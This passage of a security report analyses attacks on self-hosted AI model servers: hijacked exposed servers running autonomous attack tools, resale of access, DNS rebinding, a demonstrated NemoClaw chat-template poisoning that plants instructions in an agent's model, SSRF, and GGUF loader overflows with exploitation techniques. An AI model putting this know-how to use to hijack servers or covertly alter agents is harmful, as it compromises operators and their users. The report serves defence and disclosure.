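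*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a more aggressive tool that Symantec captured with a decoy server in the summer of 2026. It instructed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request described about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. A day later, another address sent the decoy an encoded script that installs mining software, apparently on servers for security cameras. The decoy ran neither the instructions nor the script, so the case shows what the operators wanted to do but not whether they had done it elsewhere.

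In all these cases the attacker brought the tools and needed only a model to choose among them. This affects how to interpret SentinelLABS's finding that over 48% of exposed hosts advertise "tool-calling capabilities". SentinelLABS treats this as the most serious risk because, it says, such hosts can execute code and reach other systems. But an Ollama server advertises tool calling when its model can write a request for a tool in the right format. The program that calls the server normally supplies and runs the tools. The 48% is therefore a fair estimate of how many hosts an attacker's program could use to choose among its tools, but it doesn't show that nearly half would give a stranger access to the owner's files.

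*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploit LiteLLM gateways, harvest credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A gateway can be a more valuable target than a single Ollama server because it may hold the keys to a company's paid accounts.

### Access for resale

Other intruders sell the access. Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace one such business in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, written for the company Pillar Security. Automated scanners look for open model servers. Machines connected with the website silver.inc then test these servers by listing the models, trying placeholder keys and judging the quality of the answers. The website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

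On average, the tests reached Pillar's decoys two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the business either watches the results of search engines such as Shodan or runs its own scanners. The evidence for the testing is good, since the requests came from an address that Cohen and Fogel tie to silver.inc, but the evidence that customers' requests then run on the open servers is more indirect. Customers presumably want the well-known commercial models, which an ordinary Ollama server can't supply but a gateway with a company's paid keys could. A server with a small model renamed gpt-4o could also pass if the customer didn't notice, although nobody has connected the renamed models in Rapid7's scan with this business.

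The 35,000 attack sessions usually cited in accounts of silver.inc came from several groups over 40 days, according to a longer version of Cohen and Fogel's report. Another group was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. By late January 2026, these searches made up 60% of the traffic. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that group and silver.inc, so the 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of the size of the resale business.

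### What decoys can show about frequency

Nearly all the detailed cases come from honeypots, which are decoy servers. Their records show what intruders want, because a request to a model server contains the instructions, the conversation and the descriptions of any tools. They also show how soon strangers arrive. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the company Vectoral put 14 honeypots online in late October 2026, imitating Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, and received the first malicious request within five hours.

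This probably applies to real servers too, because a scanner that tries every address can't distinguish them from decoys in advance. The owner of an open Ollama server should therefore expect a first visit within hours or days.

The totals are much harder to interpret. Vectoral's decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, but about three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, for example by fetching the model list or the version. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, ever sent a request to generate anything with a model. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, and most of those were also reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys or searches for configuration files. The number of addresses also isn't the number of people, since Sysdig's one intruder used four addresses.

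A honeypot can't show how many real servers have been abused. It accepts requests that might fail on a real machine, where the model may be too slow or too weak to run an attack tool. Many honeypots don't carry out the requests they receive, so their records don't show what damage would have followed. The companies that run them also sell protection against such attacks and naturally write about the most striking ones. Zenity Labs notes that some abuse is mundane, such as a stranger running a chatbot at the owner's expense. Nobody has published a good estimate of how common that is compared with running attack tools.

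The owners of real servers could supply the missing numbers, but they would have trouble noticing intruders. Clark points out that an open server found by a stranger is usually one its owner isn't watching. Even an owner who looked would see a busy machine and an open port, and would have to read the requests to learn what the model had been doing.

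## How attackers reach servers on private networks

Routers on the public internet don't forward traffic to private addresses such as 192.168.0.10, so an outsider can't connect directly to a server at one. Many machines inside the network can, and the attacker only needs to get one of them to make the connection, such as an employee's laptop with a web page open or the model server itself.

### The same-origin rule

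A browser runs code from every site its user visits. The same-origin policy prevents code on one site from reading the user's data on another, such as their mail. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a hostname and a port, for example http, localhost and 11434. Code from one origin can send some kinds of request to another, but it can't read the replies unless the other server permits it. Before sending other kinds, such as deletions, the browser checks whether the server accepts them. Servers give these permissions through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

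Servers can use two headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request, to help check where the request came from. The Origin header names the site whose code made the request, and the Host header gives the server name from the requested address. Code on a page can't change either header. If a page on a hostile site tries to delete a model from the visitor's Ollama server, the Origin header contains the hostile site's name, and Ollama rejects the request.

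### How DNS rebinding gets round it

The same-origin rule compares hostnames, but connections go to IP addresses. DNS translates hostnames into IP addresses, and a domain's owner chooses the address. In DNS rebinding, the attacker changes the address of their own domain while the victim has a page from it open.

Suppose the lawyer from the first section opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker serves the page on port 11434, the port Ollama uses, because the port is part of the origin. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS entry to 127.0.0.1. When code on the page next sends a request to its own hostname, the browser looks the name up again and connects to Ollama on the lawyer's computer. The hostname and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the request as going to the same site and lets the page read the reply.

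The attacker needs no access to the lawyer's network or DNS settings. Doussot (2024) reports in *Technical Advisory* that rebinding can take as little as three seconds. The attack can also work on programs that collect web pages automatically, since they may use a browser that runs without a screen or a person present.

A server can block this attack by rejecting any request whose Host header is not on a list of accepted names. The browser puts the attacker's domain in that header because the request is addressed to that domain, whereas a legitimate program on the same machine would normally use localhost.

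Ollama had no effective protection of this kind before version 0.1.29. In March 2024 Doussot, of the security company NCC Group, showed that a web page could use Ollama's whole API even if the server listened only on loopback. The page could also upload files from the victim's computer to the attacker's registry by combining the create and push operations. Ollama's developers wrote a fix for the flaw, CVE-2024-28224, on the day they received the report and released the fix six days later.

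Doussot recommended encryption and a login in addition to checking the Host header. Encryption helps because the browser requires a certificate for the attacker's domain, which the local server can't present.

### NemoClaw and the check that Ollama skipped

NVIDIA NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. The agent can use a cloud model or a local one served by Ollama. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes how a single visit to a web page could give an attacker control of that Ollama server. This is the Oasis Security finding mentioned earlier, in which an attacker rewrites a model's chat template.

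OpenShell runs the agent in a Docker container, where it can't reach an Ollama server on the host's loopback address. NemoClaw solved this by setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0:11434, which also made Ollama reachable from everywhere else on the network. The installer told users that it was "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which was true but left out the wider access.

The setting also disabled Ollama's Host header check, which few users would expect. Ollama checks the header only when its bind address is loopback, presumably because a server on a network may have legitimate names that Ollama can't know in advance. The Origin check was still active, but it accepts a request whose Origin and Host match, and after rebinding both contain the attacker's domain.

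Once past the checks, the page could call every operation in Ollama's API. Itach and Luz used this to change how the agent's model behaved. They first considered putting a hidden system prompt in the model, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. The chat template is harder to override because Ollama applies it to everything the agent sends, including the system prompt. An attacker can read the existing template, add an instruction to it and save the modified model under its old name, and the instruction remains when the user starts a new chat.

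Itach and Luz call the change invisible to the user, because the model's name, size and other details look the same. An owner who kept a copy of the original template could still find the change by comparing that copy with the output of Ollama's show operation, but few are likely to do so without a reason.

In the demonstration, the agent first answered a question normally. After the researchers opened the hostile page, the agent's next answer to the same question contained a marker they had planted, which proves that the whole chain works. Luz told The Hacker News that the test used Firefox on macOS (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). Itach and Luz also suggest that planted instructions could make an agent write insecure code or send files to the attacker, but that would depend on whether the model obeyed and what the agent was allowed to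 do. The sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to the host machine, but not what the agent does with access its owner has granted, for example to a company's source code. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August 2026, when the researchers published.

### What the official record leaves out

The official entry for the flaw, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026), gives a narrower description that doesn't mention web pages or chat templates. In it, NVIDIA says that NemoClaw for Linux lets a remote attacker use the model server without logging in, which may expose information or make the server unavailable.

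The CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1 reflects this narrower account. It is calculated for an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network, with no action by the victim and no effect on data integrity, as when a colleague connects directly to port 11434. In the attack that Itach and Luz demonstrated, the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, the victim has to open a page, and the model is altered. The same formula gives that attack 8.8 if the impact on integrity is rated high. The difference is small, but an administrator who read only the official entry could wrongly conclude that an office firewall was enough.

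### What NVIDIA changed

On Linux and macOS, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on 127.0.0.1, according to NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*. Containers connect to a proxy that listens on all interfaces at port 11435 and forwards requests to Ollama only if they carry a secret token. OpenShell adds the token to the agent's requests as they leave the sandbox, so the agent never has it. A hostile web page doesn't have it either, and any request it sends to port 11434 would face Ollama's Host check, which is working again.

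The sources disagree on when the fix arrived. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux. However, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's bulletin lists Linux versions only up to 0.0.25 as affected, and NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, written for version 0.0.31, already describes the proxy. The discrepancy matters little to anyone with a recent copy, since NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.106 by 10 August 2026. In that version, NVIDIA also stopped the proxy from working by default with an Ollama server that listens beyond loopback.

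When the researchers published, NemoClaw still set Ollama to 0.0.0.0 on Windows and only displayed a warning. By late November, NVIDIA's instructions used 127.0.0.1 on Windows too. NemoClaw now also tests a Windows Ollama server by sending it a request with an untrusted Host header, and uses the server only if it rejects the request. This is a better test than reading the configuration because it shows whether the protection works.

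NVIDIA's changes protect NemoClaw users, but other people also set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0. In August, Ollama's instructions for NemoClaw still recommended that setting inside containers and inside WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows. Publishing a container's port only on the host's loopback address keeps other machines out, but Ollama still listens on 0.0.0.0 inside the container and, if it works as Itach and Luz describe, skips the Host check. A web page open in a browser on the host could then reach Ollama through DNS rebinding.

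### What browsers now block

Browsers have begun to close this route. Chrome took the first step in version 94, which blocked requests to private networks from public websites that don't use encryption, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment* reports that, since version 142, Chrome asks the user for permission when a public website tries to contact a local or loopback address. Microsoft's Edge has had the same prompt since version 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025).

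This should stop the NemoClaw attack in those browsers. Chrome classifies a destination by the address it resolves to, so a domain that starts resolving to 127.0.0.1 counts as loopback (Chrome for Developers, 2025). The attacker's page also cannot ask for the permission, because it has to use plain HTTP to match Ollama's origin and only pages loaded over an encrypted connection can ask.

The protection has gaps. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, says the restrictions apply in browsers that support the new specification, and the researchers' attack worked in Firefox. A user may click "allow" without understanding the question, particularly if the page claims to need access to a printer. Chrome's rule covers requests from public sites to local addresses and from local sites to loopback, but not from one local address to another, so a hostile page on a company's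 internal website could still try to reach a model server elsewhere in the office. The server therefore needs its own Host check even if everyone in the office uses Chrome.

### Making the server fetch an address

An attacker can also use a server's own connections. Many model servers fetch models, images and other files from the web on request. If a server doesn't check the address a caller gives it, the caller can make it send requests to addresses the caller can't reach directly. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). The redirect flaw in Ollama's tensor downloader, described earlier, was one example.

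A flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, became public in April 2026. Some of the models it serves can interpret pictures, and a caller can supply a picture's web address instead of the picture itself. LMDeploy downloaded whatever was at that address without first checking whether it belonged to a private network. An attacker could therefore exploit the flaw by asking for a description of a picture and giving an internal address, without uploading a harmful file or corrupting the server's memory.

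On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service. Amazon's is at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the machine itself. The credentials it issues can open the company's storage or databases. Other possible targets include databases, administration pages and other model servers whose owners set no password because the network was private.

How much the attacker gains depends on the response and on the type of request. An image loader that receives a page of text will normally fail to decode it, and the caller may see only an error. But differences between error messages, or in how long they take, can reveal which internal machines exist and which ports are open. Image downloads use GET, the web's ordinary request for reading. A GET request to an Ollama server can list the models but can't delete or create one, because those operations need other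 request types. Newer versions of Amazon's metadata service also require a token that a plain GET request can't obtain.

The usual fix is to reject internal addresses, but it is easy to leave one out. CVELogic's *nvidia nemoclaw CVE Vulnerabilities* lists an example, CVE-2026-24231, in which NemoClaw's function for blocking internal addresses did not block those beginning with 0. On many systems, a connection to 0.0.0.0 goes to the machine itself. The risk was smaller than in LMDeploy because the attacker had to get the address into a configuration file or a command.

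Rebinding can defeat such a filter too. If a program looks up a hostname, approves the address and then looks the name up again to connect, the second lookup may return a different address. To prevent this, the program has to connect to the address it approved. NemoClaw 0.0.106 does this for private servers the operator has chosen to trust, by storing the approved addresses with the hostname.

### Attackers who are already inside

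An attacker who already has access to the network needs none of these techniques. Itach and Luz point out that while NemoClaw kept Ollama on 0.0.0.0, any device on the same network could call the API directly, including a guest's phone or a hijacked security camera. If an office model server requires no login, an attacker who infects one employee's laptop or steals a password for the company's remote-access system can use the server as freely as the staff do.

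The browser protections and the Host check both rely on the browser to behave correctly even when it runs malicious code. They don't help here because the attacker isn't using a browser, and an ordinary program can set the Host and Origin headers to any value.

Restricting a server to loopback does not normally protect it from other users of the same computer. A university department might have one powerful machine on which each researcher has an account. The operating system can stop them from reading each other's files, but the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, is the same for all of them. If one researcher starts Ollama, the others can normally connect to it and delete or replace models, even if they don't have permission to open the model files.

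A token such as the one NemoClaw's proxy requires would keep out a guest or another account on the machine. It helps less when an authorized user's laptop is infected, because the attacker may find the token there. Restricting the token to chat would limit the damage, since the attacker could use the model but couldn't replace it for everyone else.

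## How errors in reading GGUF files corrupt memory

The part of an inference engine that reads model files, called the loader, uses the description at the start of a GGUF file to reserve memory and place each tensor. Whoever supplies the weights also supplies that description. If it is false and the loader accepts it, the engine can read or write memory that holds other data.

### The order of a GGUF file

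Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, specifies a fixed order for the parts of a file. The header comes first and contains the letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, each with a name and a value, such as the model's architecture or its licence. One entry, the alignment, sets the number of bytes that each tensor's starting position must be a multiple of. The default is 32.

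A description of each tensor follows the metadata. It gives the tensor's name, dimensions, the format of its numbers and its offset, which is the distance from the start of the tensor data to the start of that tensor. A few zero bytes then pad the file to the next multiple of the alignment, and the rest of the file is the weights.

| Part | Numbers the file's author chooses | What the loader uses them for |
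|---|---|---|
| Header | Version (32 bits), number of tensors (64), number of metadata entries (64) | How many items to read, and how long a list to reserve for them |
| Metadata | Length of each name and text (64), type of each value (32), number of items in each array (64), and the values, including the alignment | How many bytes to read for each entry, and how to build the model in memory |
| Tensor descriptions | Length of the name (64), number of dimensions (32), length of each dimension (64), number format (32), offset (64) | How large each tensor is, and where it starts |
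| Padding | None of its own; its length follows from the alignment | Where the tensor data starts |
| Tensor data | The weights | The model's arithmetic |

Most of these fields are 64 bits wide, which leaves room for models far larger than today's but also lets a file of less than a kilobyte declare a tensor too big for any computer. No field records the length of the whole file, so a loader has to get that length from the operating system to check the declared sizes against it.

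The specification sets some limits, such as four dimensions per tensor and 64 bytes per tensor name, but only the loader can enforce them. Loaders don't always follow the specification exactly. For example, the specification requires the alignment to be a multiple of 8, while llama.cpp's loader requires a power of 2. As a result, llama.cpp rejects an alignment of 24, which the specification allows, and accepts 4, which it doesn't. This mismatch is probably harmless, but one program can accept a file that another rejects.

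### From a tensor's shape to its size

The loader calculates how many bytes a tensor needs from its dimensions and its number format:

size in bytes = (number of elements ÷ block size) × bytes per block

The block size is needed because quantised formats store weights in small blocks that share a scaling factor, and the loader can only count whole blocks. In Q4_0, for example, a block holds 32 weights and takes 18 bytes. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 elements, or 524,288 blocks, and needs 9,437,184 bytes. In an unquantised 32-bit format, the block size is 1 and each block takes 4 bytes, so the same tensor needs 67,108,864 bytes.

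The result has to fit into a variable. A 64-bit variable can hold any whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and counting past that limit starts again from 0, like a car's mileage counter that has run out of digits. Suppose a file declares a tensor with 2^62 elements of 4 bytes each. The tensor needs 2^62 × 4 = 2^64 bytes (about 18 exabytes), which is one more than the variable can hold, so the variable stores 0.

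The loader now reserves almost no memory for the tensor, but the description still gives it 2^62 elements. Code that fills in the tensor element by element writes past the end of the reserved block almost immediately. Usually the program crashes. If it doesn't, a read may return another part of the program's data, and a write may replace that data with values from the file. In the worst case, a write replaces the address of code the program is about to run, which may let the attacker choose what runs.

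Programmers can prevent the overflow by having the loader check the number of elements before it calculates the size, rather than checking the size afterwards. The loader divides the largest number the size variable can hold by the bytes per element, and rejects the file if its element count exceeds the result.

llama.cpp's loader needed this kind of check by 2024. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that it multiplied the number of tensors by 88, the number of bytes that each description took up in memory, without checking the result. A file with a huge tensor count made the loader reserve too short a list and write past its end. Today's loader divides first. But a loader contains many such calculations, and each of them needs its own check.

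### One total, repaired twice

CVE-2025-53630 was an integer overflow in llama.cpp's model loader. According to *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, the loader added up the sizes of all the tensors without checking whether the total fitted into 64 bits. It then reserved one block of memory for that total and located each tensor by adding its offset to the start of the block.

To illustrate with smaller numbers, suppose a variable can hold values only up to 255 and a file contains tensors of 200 and 60 bytes. The total is 260, which the variable stores as 4. The loader reserves a 4-byte block but places the 60-byte tensor 200 bytes from the block's start, far past its end.

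The loader did check that each offset equaled the total size of the tensors before it, which rules out gaps and overlaps. The offset of 200 in the example satisfies this rule, so the file passes.

The advisory includes a small test program that prints the first ten numbers of each tensor. The program crashed when it reached the misplaced tensor, which shows that a file can direct the engine to memory outside the block. The advisory also warns of leaked information and writes outside the block. Both follow from the code, but the test didn't produce either.

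llama.cpp's developers fixed the addition in July 2025. Before adding a tensor's size, the loader now subtracts the running total from the largest possible number and rejects the file if the remainder is too small. In the example, 255 − 200 leaves 55, which isn't enough for a tensor of 60 bytes.

The repair didn't add a check to another addition a few lines further down. There, the loader added the size of the weights to the size of the bookkeeping data for each tensor, because the reserved block has to hold both. In the small example, 250 bytes of weights pass the new check because 250 is less than 255. Adding 10 bytes of bookkeeping data makes the total 260, and the variable again stores 4.

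This second overflow is CVE-2026-27940. The CVE record, MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026), places it in the calculation of the block's size and describes it as a bypass of the earlier fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keeps a public copy of the loader on the code-search site Searchfox. The November 2025 version contains both the new check and the unchecked addition below it.

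The second overflow, CVE-2026-27940, was more dangerous than CVE-2025-53630 because the loader corrupted memory itself, by copying the weights from the file into a block that was too small, rather than misplacing a tensor that caused harm when something later used it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, puts the overrun at 528 bytes or more, all under the attacker's control. The loader reports an error if it reads fewer bytes than expected, but it checks this only after the copy has overwritten the neighbouring memory.

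llama.cpp's developers fixed the second addition in build b8146. NVD published its entry on 12 March 2026, eight months after the entry for the original flaw.

In both flaws, the faulty steps run only when a program asks the loader for the weights as well as the tensor descriptions, a condition that NVD's descriptions leave out. A product that asks only for the tensor descriptions can therefore contain a vulnerable build of llama.cpp without being open to this attack. An operator would have to read the product's source code to check what it requests, and installing the update is less work.

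### The size of a single tensor

CVE-2026-33298 is an overflow one step earlier, in ggml_nbytes, the function that calculates the size of one tensor. For unquantised formats, the function multiplies the length of each dimension, less one, by the distance in memory between neighbouring entries in that dimension, then adds up the results. If a file's dimensions make one of these products equal 2^64, that product becomes 0 and adds nothing to the calculated size.

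The function can then return about 4 MB for a tensor that needs exabytes, according to the CVE description that the security company Intruder reproduces. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) traces the flaw to the loader, which checked that the number of elements was below 2^63 but didn't check the number of bytes. A tensor with 2^62 elements of 4 bytes each passes that check even though it can't fit into memory.

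The fixes to the two additions don't help here. They reject tensor sizes whose total is too large, but this size was already wrong before the additions, and 4 MB is small enough to pass.

The advisory recommends arithmetic functions that report an overflow instead of returning the wrong number, and a check on the total size in bytes. It lists remote code execution as a possible result, but its test case causes a crash.

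The advisory lists builds before b7437 as affected and b7824 as the fixed build, which leaves the status of the builds in between unclear. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, counts everything before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading. The record appeared on 24 March 2026, after the one for CVE-2026-27940, but the fix came in an earlier build. Build b7824 therefore still has the faulty addition described in CVE-2026-27940, and operators need b8146 or later.

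### From one wrong bit to running commands

Turning a memory error into control of a machine takes a lot of work, which advisories rarely show. Paul Gerste, a researcher at the code-checking company Sonar, did that work for a flaw in Ollama. He had hoped to use it at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025, a contest that pays for working attacks and that included AI software for the first time. *Lethal Language Models* (Gerste, 2025), his talk at the hack.lu conference that October, describes how he failed to do so but later succeeded in exploiting the flaw.

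The flaw was in Ollama's C++ code for mllama, a family of models that can read pictures as well as text. One metadata field gave the model's number of layers, and another listed the layers that needed a special mark. The code reserved a list with one entry per layer and marked the entries for the layers in the second field, without checking that those layers existed. If the first field was 40 and the second included layer 5,000, the code wrote the mark far beyond the end of the list.

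This error looks weak because the attacker can choose where to write, but the code always writes "true". C++ stores each entry in a list of true/false values as a single bit, so each bad entry can only change one bit from 0 to 1, and no later entry can change it back.

The packing helped the attacker, because someone who can set any bit in memory that contains only zeros can build any number there. Gerste explains in *Ollama Remote Code Execution* that a structure within reach of the list held the addresses of functions that the engine calls while it generates text. Several of the addresses were empty, and Ollama normally skipped them. Gerste's file filled one in, and Ollama called the address he had chosen. He then combined fragments of Ollama's own code so that the program ran the text of a later prompt as a system command.

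The file also had to be a working model, because Ollama calls these functions only after it has loaded the model and started to generate text. Gerste spent a long time building a model of a few kilobytes that passed every other check.

Gerste's attack achieved code execution on a copy of Ollama that he had compiled himself, in which the program's code always sits at the same addresses. The official releases are position-independent executables, which the operating system can load at an unpredictable address. The attacker would first have to learn that address, and Gerste saw almost no chance of doing so before the damage was done. He thought a different route would probably work against the official releases but didn't try it.

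Ollama's developers had removed the flaw before Gerste reported it on 15 May 2025. Version 0.7.0, released two days earlier, replaced the C++ code for these models with Go, which checks at run time that every index falls within the list.

### Where Go hands over to C++

Go's checks apply only within Go code. Patrick Ventuzelo and Nabih Benazzouz of FuzzingLabs, a Paris security company, found a flaw at the boundary of that code while preparing for the same contest. They used fuzzing, which means giving a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

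Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, describe a metadata field that could be longer than Ollama's C++ code allowed for. Ollama's Go code accepted the long text and passed it to the C++ code, which was written on the assumption that the Go code had already checked it. The C++ code copied the text into a fixed-size buffer with strcpy, a C function that copies until it reaches a zero byte, regardless of how much room there is. The text overran the buffer and overwrote the heap memory after it.

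The Go code correctly accepted strings of any length, because Go allows them, and the C++ code was safe as long as the strings fit in the memory set aside for them. The length limit existed only in the C++ code, and neither part checked strings from the file against it. GGUF stores each string's length before the string itself, so the number needed for the check was available.

Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite two weeks before the contest, when Ventuzelo and Benazzouz had nearly finished an attack that used it. Nobody entered an attack on Ollama.

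Gerste had found a similar flaw, in which strcpy copied a metadata field into a 32-byte buffer. He stopped pursuing it because the program didn't seem to use the overwritten data in any dangerous way. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz thought theirs could clearly lead to remote code execution. The two may be the same flaw, although neither account connects them. If so, experts who studied the same code disagreed about whether an attacker could exploit it, and an operator would probably be unable to judge that from an advisory.

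### Fields that contradict each other

In each case, the field was acceptable by itself but caused an error when combined with another limit. The number of elements in CVE-2026-33298 and the individual dimensions were below the loader's limit, but they produced a number too large for its variable. Gerste's layer numbers were ordinary 32-bit numbers, but they were out of range for the number of layers. The FuzzingLabs text was ordinary, but it did not fit in the C++ structure.

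In the talk *AI Security at Scale*, Keys finds the same pattern of memory errors in llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang, TensorFlow Lite and other programs. Sizes may conflict, as when a tensor is larger than the memory allocated for it, counts that should match may differ, or an index may refer to an item that doesn't exist. Keys also traces a case in GPTQModel, a quantisation tool, in which values from a model file made a graphics card read outside the memory reserved for the data. Such errors can therefore affect the graphics card's memory as well as the heap.

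The fields can also contradict the length of the file itself. Vulners' *Ollama contains a heap out-of-bounds read vulnerability in the GGUF model loader* describes a tensor whose declared offset and size lie beyond the end of the file, which led to the memory leak during quantisation. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65315* describes how Ollama's GGUF reader reserved memory using lengths and counts from the file without checking them against the number of bytes left. A file of less than a kilobyte could make the server try to reserve more memory than the machine had, and crash it. This reader is written in Go, which prevented memory corruption but not the crash.

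A file can also be longer than its fields account for. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found Windows malware after the last tensor in files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. A loader that follows the offsets never reads those bytes, so the model works normally. Subtracting the position where the last tensor ends from the file's length would reveal both kinds of mismatch.

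It is hard to say how many such errors remain. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several more in llama.cpp's GGUF readers in May, and Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten llama.cpp flaws in August, not all of them in file loading. However, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) detected no crashes or memory corruption when it altered the dimensions, offsets, sizes and header fields of GGUF files and also ran an automatic fuzzer, for more than 12 million attempts in 24 hours. The parser, the code that reads the file's structure, rejected all the deliberately malformed files.

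That is good evidence that simple damage to a file no longer gets past the parser, but weaker evidence about contradictory fields. A fuzzer that changes values more or less at random is unlikely to produce several dimensions whose product is just above 2^64, and a day is a short run. The test also covered the parser, while the flaws that Gerste and FuzzingLabs found were in code that uses the metadata afterwards. The researchers accept that there may be flaws outside the inputs they tried.

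### Why one flaw has several severity scores

Published severity scores for CVE-2025-53630 differ. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) gives 8.9 ("high") and names GitHub as the source of the score. *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), a page by the security company Tenable, gives 9.3 ("critical") under the same version of CVSS and 8.8 under an older one. Tenable's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) gives 7.8 for CVE-2026-27940, the closely related flaw in the same function.

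| Flaw | Score | CVSS version | Type of attack | Does a user have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53630, in Tenable | 9.3 | 4.0 | Network | No |
| CVE-2025-53630, in NVD | 8.9 | 4.0 | Network | No |
| CVE-2025-53630, in Tenable | 8.8 | 3.0 | Network | Yes |
| CVE-2026-27940, in Tenable | 7.8 | 3.1 | Local | Yes |
| CVE-2026-33298, in Intruder | 7.8 | 3.1 | Local | Yes |

GitHub scored the flaw 8.9, below Tenable's 9.3, because GitHub took into account that only a demonstration of the attack was known and Tenable did not.

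The scores of 8.8 and 7.8 differ only in whether the attack is classed as coming over a network or as local. A model file usually arrives over the internet, which suggests a network attack, but the flaw is in code that reads a file on the machine's own disk, and the attack would work just as well from a USB stick.

The official guidance favours rating flaws in reading files as "local". Under the definitions in the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator*, tricking a user into opening a malicious document is a local attack. The security company Tripwire quotes a rule that flaws in reading documents are local regardless of how the document reaches the victim, but complains that one of the official worked examples has a network score. In NVD, an analyst applied the rule to an unrelated flaw, changing the type of attack to local because the program reads the file locally.

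Not everyone follows the rule. In 2024, Talos scored a GGUF flaw 8.8 and classified it as a network attack that requires user interaction. GitHub classified CVE-2025-53630 as a network attack but, eight months later, classified CVE-2026-27940 as a local one, although the llama.cpp code had not become harder to reach.

The rule fits desktop programs, where a person downloads a model and opens it, but fits model servers badly. An anonymous caller can make an open Ollama server fetch and load a file from a hostile registry with no user involved. If this can trigger a flaw in the loader, version 3.1 of the formula gives the flaw 9.8 instead of 7.8. Under CVSS guidance, analysts should also score a flaw in a shared library for a reasonable worst case among the programs that use it, which would favour the higher score for llama.cpp. An operator who sorts updates by score should therefore check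 the type of attack first, and move a "local" file flaw to the top of the list if strangers can choose which models the server loads.

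## How quantisation leaked an Ollama server's memory

CVE-2026-7482 is a flaw in the code that Ollama used until February 2026 to convert models from one number format to another. It let anyone who could reach the server's port copy part of the server's memory into a new model file, then have Ollama upload that file to a machine of their choice. The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), credits Dor Attias and Ofek Itach of Cyera, who named the flaw Bleeding Llama.

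As with the flaws in the previous section, the file's description does not match its contents, but here the faulty code only reads memory instead of overwriting it. Overwriting memory often crashes a program, which its owner may notice, but a server can leak the contents of its memory this way and keep working normally.

### How Ollama converts a model

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Somebody whose graphics card has little memory may want a more compact copy, which Ollama can make. The user uploads the model file, then calls create with the new model's name and desired format. According to Cyera, Ollama converts the model only if the request names a format and the file is a GGUF file that is not already in that format.

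Ollama copies the name and shape of each tensor into a new, empty model and then fills in the tensors one at a time. Some tensors keep their old format. Version 0.9.0, for instance, doesn't convert the parts of a model that process images. It also stores certain sensitive tensors more precisely than the user asked.

For each conversion, Ollama first turns the tensor into F32, the format for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and then into the requested format. This reduces the number of functions programmers have to write. With ten formats, direct conversion would need 90 separate functions, while going through F32 needs at most two per format, or 20.

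In F16, the common 16-bit format, the 4,096 by 4,096 tensor from the previous section occupies 33,554,432 bytes. In F32 it temporarily needs twice that. In Q8_0, which packs 32 numbers into 34 bytes, it shrinks to 17,825,792 bytes, slightly more than half its F16 size.

### Reading past the end of the data

The converter needs a count of the numbers in a tensor. Ollama calculated this by multiplying the dimensions in the file's description, but never compared the result with the amount of data in the file.

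The 0.9.0 code calculated the tensor's size in bytes from the same description and used a Go function to read up to that many bytes from the file. If the file ended sooner, the function returned the bytes it had read and no error, because it doesn't treat the end of a file as an error. Ollama's code checked for errors but didn't check how many bytes were returned.

Suppose a file declares a tensor of 1,000,000 F16 numbers but supplies only 2,000 bytes for it, at the very end of the file. Each F16 number takes 2 bytes, so the converter reads this far beyond the data:

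1,000,000 × 2 − 2,000 = 1,998,000 bytes

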